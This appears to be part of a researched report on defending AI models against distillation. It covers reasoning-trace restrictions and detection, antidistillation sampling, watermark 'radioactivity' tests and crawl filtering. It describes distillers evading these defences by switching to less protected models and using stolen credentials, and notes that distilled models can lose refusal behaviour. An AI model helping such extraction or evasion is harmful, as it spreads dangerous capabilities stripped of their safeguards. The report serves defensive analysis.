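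Anthropic has added further barriers, including software that detects attempts to obtain hidden reasoning and restrictions on moving reasoning records between models and accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data. This is the most direct evidence that any of these tools reduces copying, but it has several weaknesses:

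- The figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the reasoning text extracted from its service. If a campaign goes undetected, the estimate may miss it.
- Anthropic told the public that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the full set of defences, and that it didn't know how long the reduction would last.
- Distillers can switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model, which its staff considered less well protected.
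- The remaining data may be enough. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still 1.5 million, ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's own research found that distillation could bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

The restrictions also cause problems for legitimate users. A summary makes it harder for them to find where an answer went wrong, and researchers who study how models reason lose the material they analyze. The detection software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a developer who sends 100,000 could still have up to 100 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, which discourages repeated attempts but can also make honest customers pay for requests blocked by mistake. Some developers had to update their software to work with the new restrictions.

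### Outputs that teach less

A company could instead show the whole trace but change its wording so that a student model learns less from it. In 2025, Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling.

The teacher normally picks each text token according to its own probabilities. Antidistillation sampling adjusts them, so that at the model's normal temperature

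chance of a text token ∝ p × e^(λΔ)

where p is the teacher's own probability, Δ estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning that text token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "thus", the chance of "thus" rises to 57%.

The company can't know which student a rival will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model:

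1. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and adjusts it slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. At each step, both copies compute the probability of every possible next text token.
3. Text tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does get a positive Δ, because learning them would push a student towards the worse copy.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, using a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher could still get 70% of answers right while a student trained on its traces did worse than one that had never seen them. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

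The advantage mostly disappeared when Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning. They tried three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker versions did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained without a teacher. The strongest version did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become so bad. Even a 10% loss in performance would probably be too much for a commercial product.

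*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows reasoning traces that contain meaningless fragments and sudden changes of language but still end in the correct answer. Counting correct answers therefore underestimates the harm to people who read the reasoning. The paper proposes a method that produces cleaner traces.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites a finished trace so that people can still follow it but a student model learns less from it. One target is the model's self-talk, which contains little reasoning. This gentler approach would be much better for users, but if Javaheri and colleagues are right, a student can still recover much of the trace's value through further training because the information is preserved.

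### Traces of a watermark in the student

A watermark can help a company detect that someone has trained on its outputs, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark's preference for high-scoring words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

To test whether a suspected student model was trained on watermarked text, the owner of the watermark key collects text from the model, scores the words, and calculates the probability that a model never exposed to the watermark would score as high. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that this probability was below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. Without a watermark, detecting training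 on another model's outputs was difficult in the most realistic situations.

The tester can detect a preference this faint by having the student write as much text as the test needs. In the one-round example, unmarked text has an average score of 0.5. If training has raised the student's average to 0.505, one essay is too short to reveal the difference, but about 180,000 tokens of text are enough to push the probability of getting an average that high by chance below one in 100,000.

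The 2024 experiments used fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a trained model with selected examples. Further training may weaken the trace. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models could learn to write watermarked text, but lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. They also needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text very little. Claude's watermark is of this kind, so it may leave a weaker trace than the ones in the early experiments.

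Claude's watermark also came too late for most of the campaigns Anthropic has described, whose published figures end in July. Anthropic instead relies on account data to attribute the campaigns.

A positive test would show that the student had learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text. A student that has learned the watermark could also write text that a detector wrongly attributes to the teacher. The test works only after someone has trained the student, so it can't block that training. But a positive result could support a lawsuit or a public accusation, and the risk of exposure might deter a company that cares about its reputation.

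### Outputs that end up in web crawls

Developers also train on other companies' outputs unintentionally when they collect text from the web, where people have posted chatbot answers, AI-written articles and shared conversations. Query limits and identity checks don't prevent this, because the developer never queries the model that wrote the text. The developer may want to remove AI text, for example to keep its own model from learning another model's mistakes.

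Watermarks could help filter out AI-written pages, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how well this works on a large web crawl. As a rough calculation, suppose a crawl contains a million pages, of which 100,000 are AI-written and half of those have a watermark. A detector that finds 80% of marked pages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pages would remove about 40,500 AI pages and 9,000 human ones. The AI share would fall only from 10% to about 6%.

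Those assumptions are optimistic, because much AI text was never watermarked, and editing removes many of the watermarks that exist. A developer would also need access to every company's detector. If Anthropic and OpenAI offered a filtering service to other developers, it could reduce accidental reuse, but a company that wants to train on Claude's answers would not use it.

### Safety and commercial motives

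Anthropic argues that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the protections that normally come with them. A model trained on Claude's outputs can learn to write good code without learning to refuse requests for malware. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges it was trained on hardly mention those subjects. Savani and colleagues also note that distilled models often don't inherit the original model's safe behaviour. If a lab releases a distilled model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it.

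Critics see the accusations as an attempt to protect a lead. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calling them a "kick away the ladder" tactic. He pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Tian is hardly neutral either, and Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven labs. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication.

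Developers have a commercial motive to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Savani and colleagues describe reasoning traces as valuable intellectual property, and Anthropic complains that distillers can copy advanced abilities for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also says it has turned away meaningful revenue from distillers, involving trillions of text tokens. This counts against a purely short-term financial motive, but keeping competitors behind could easily be worth more than the lost sales.

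Lichtenberg (2026) describes the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Using stolen cards or API keys and secretly forwarding customers' data are wrong whatever one thinks of distillation. Training on answers bought under one's own name is much harder to judge.

Restrictions on reusing a model's outputs can serve both safety and commerce, though some serve one more than the other. Extra protection against copying a model's cyber and biological skills clearly serves safety. A ban on training any competing model also stops developers who would add strong safeguards, so it protects the seller's business more than the public. A company concerned mainly with safety could license its outputs as training data to developers who agree to outside testing of the new model before they release it.
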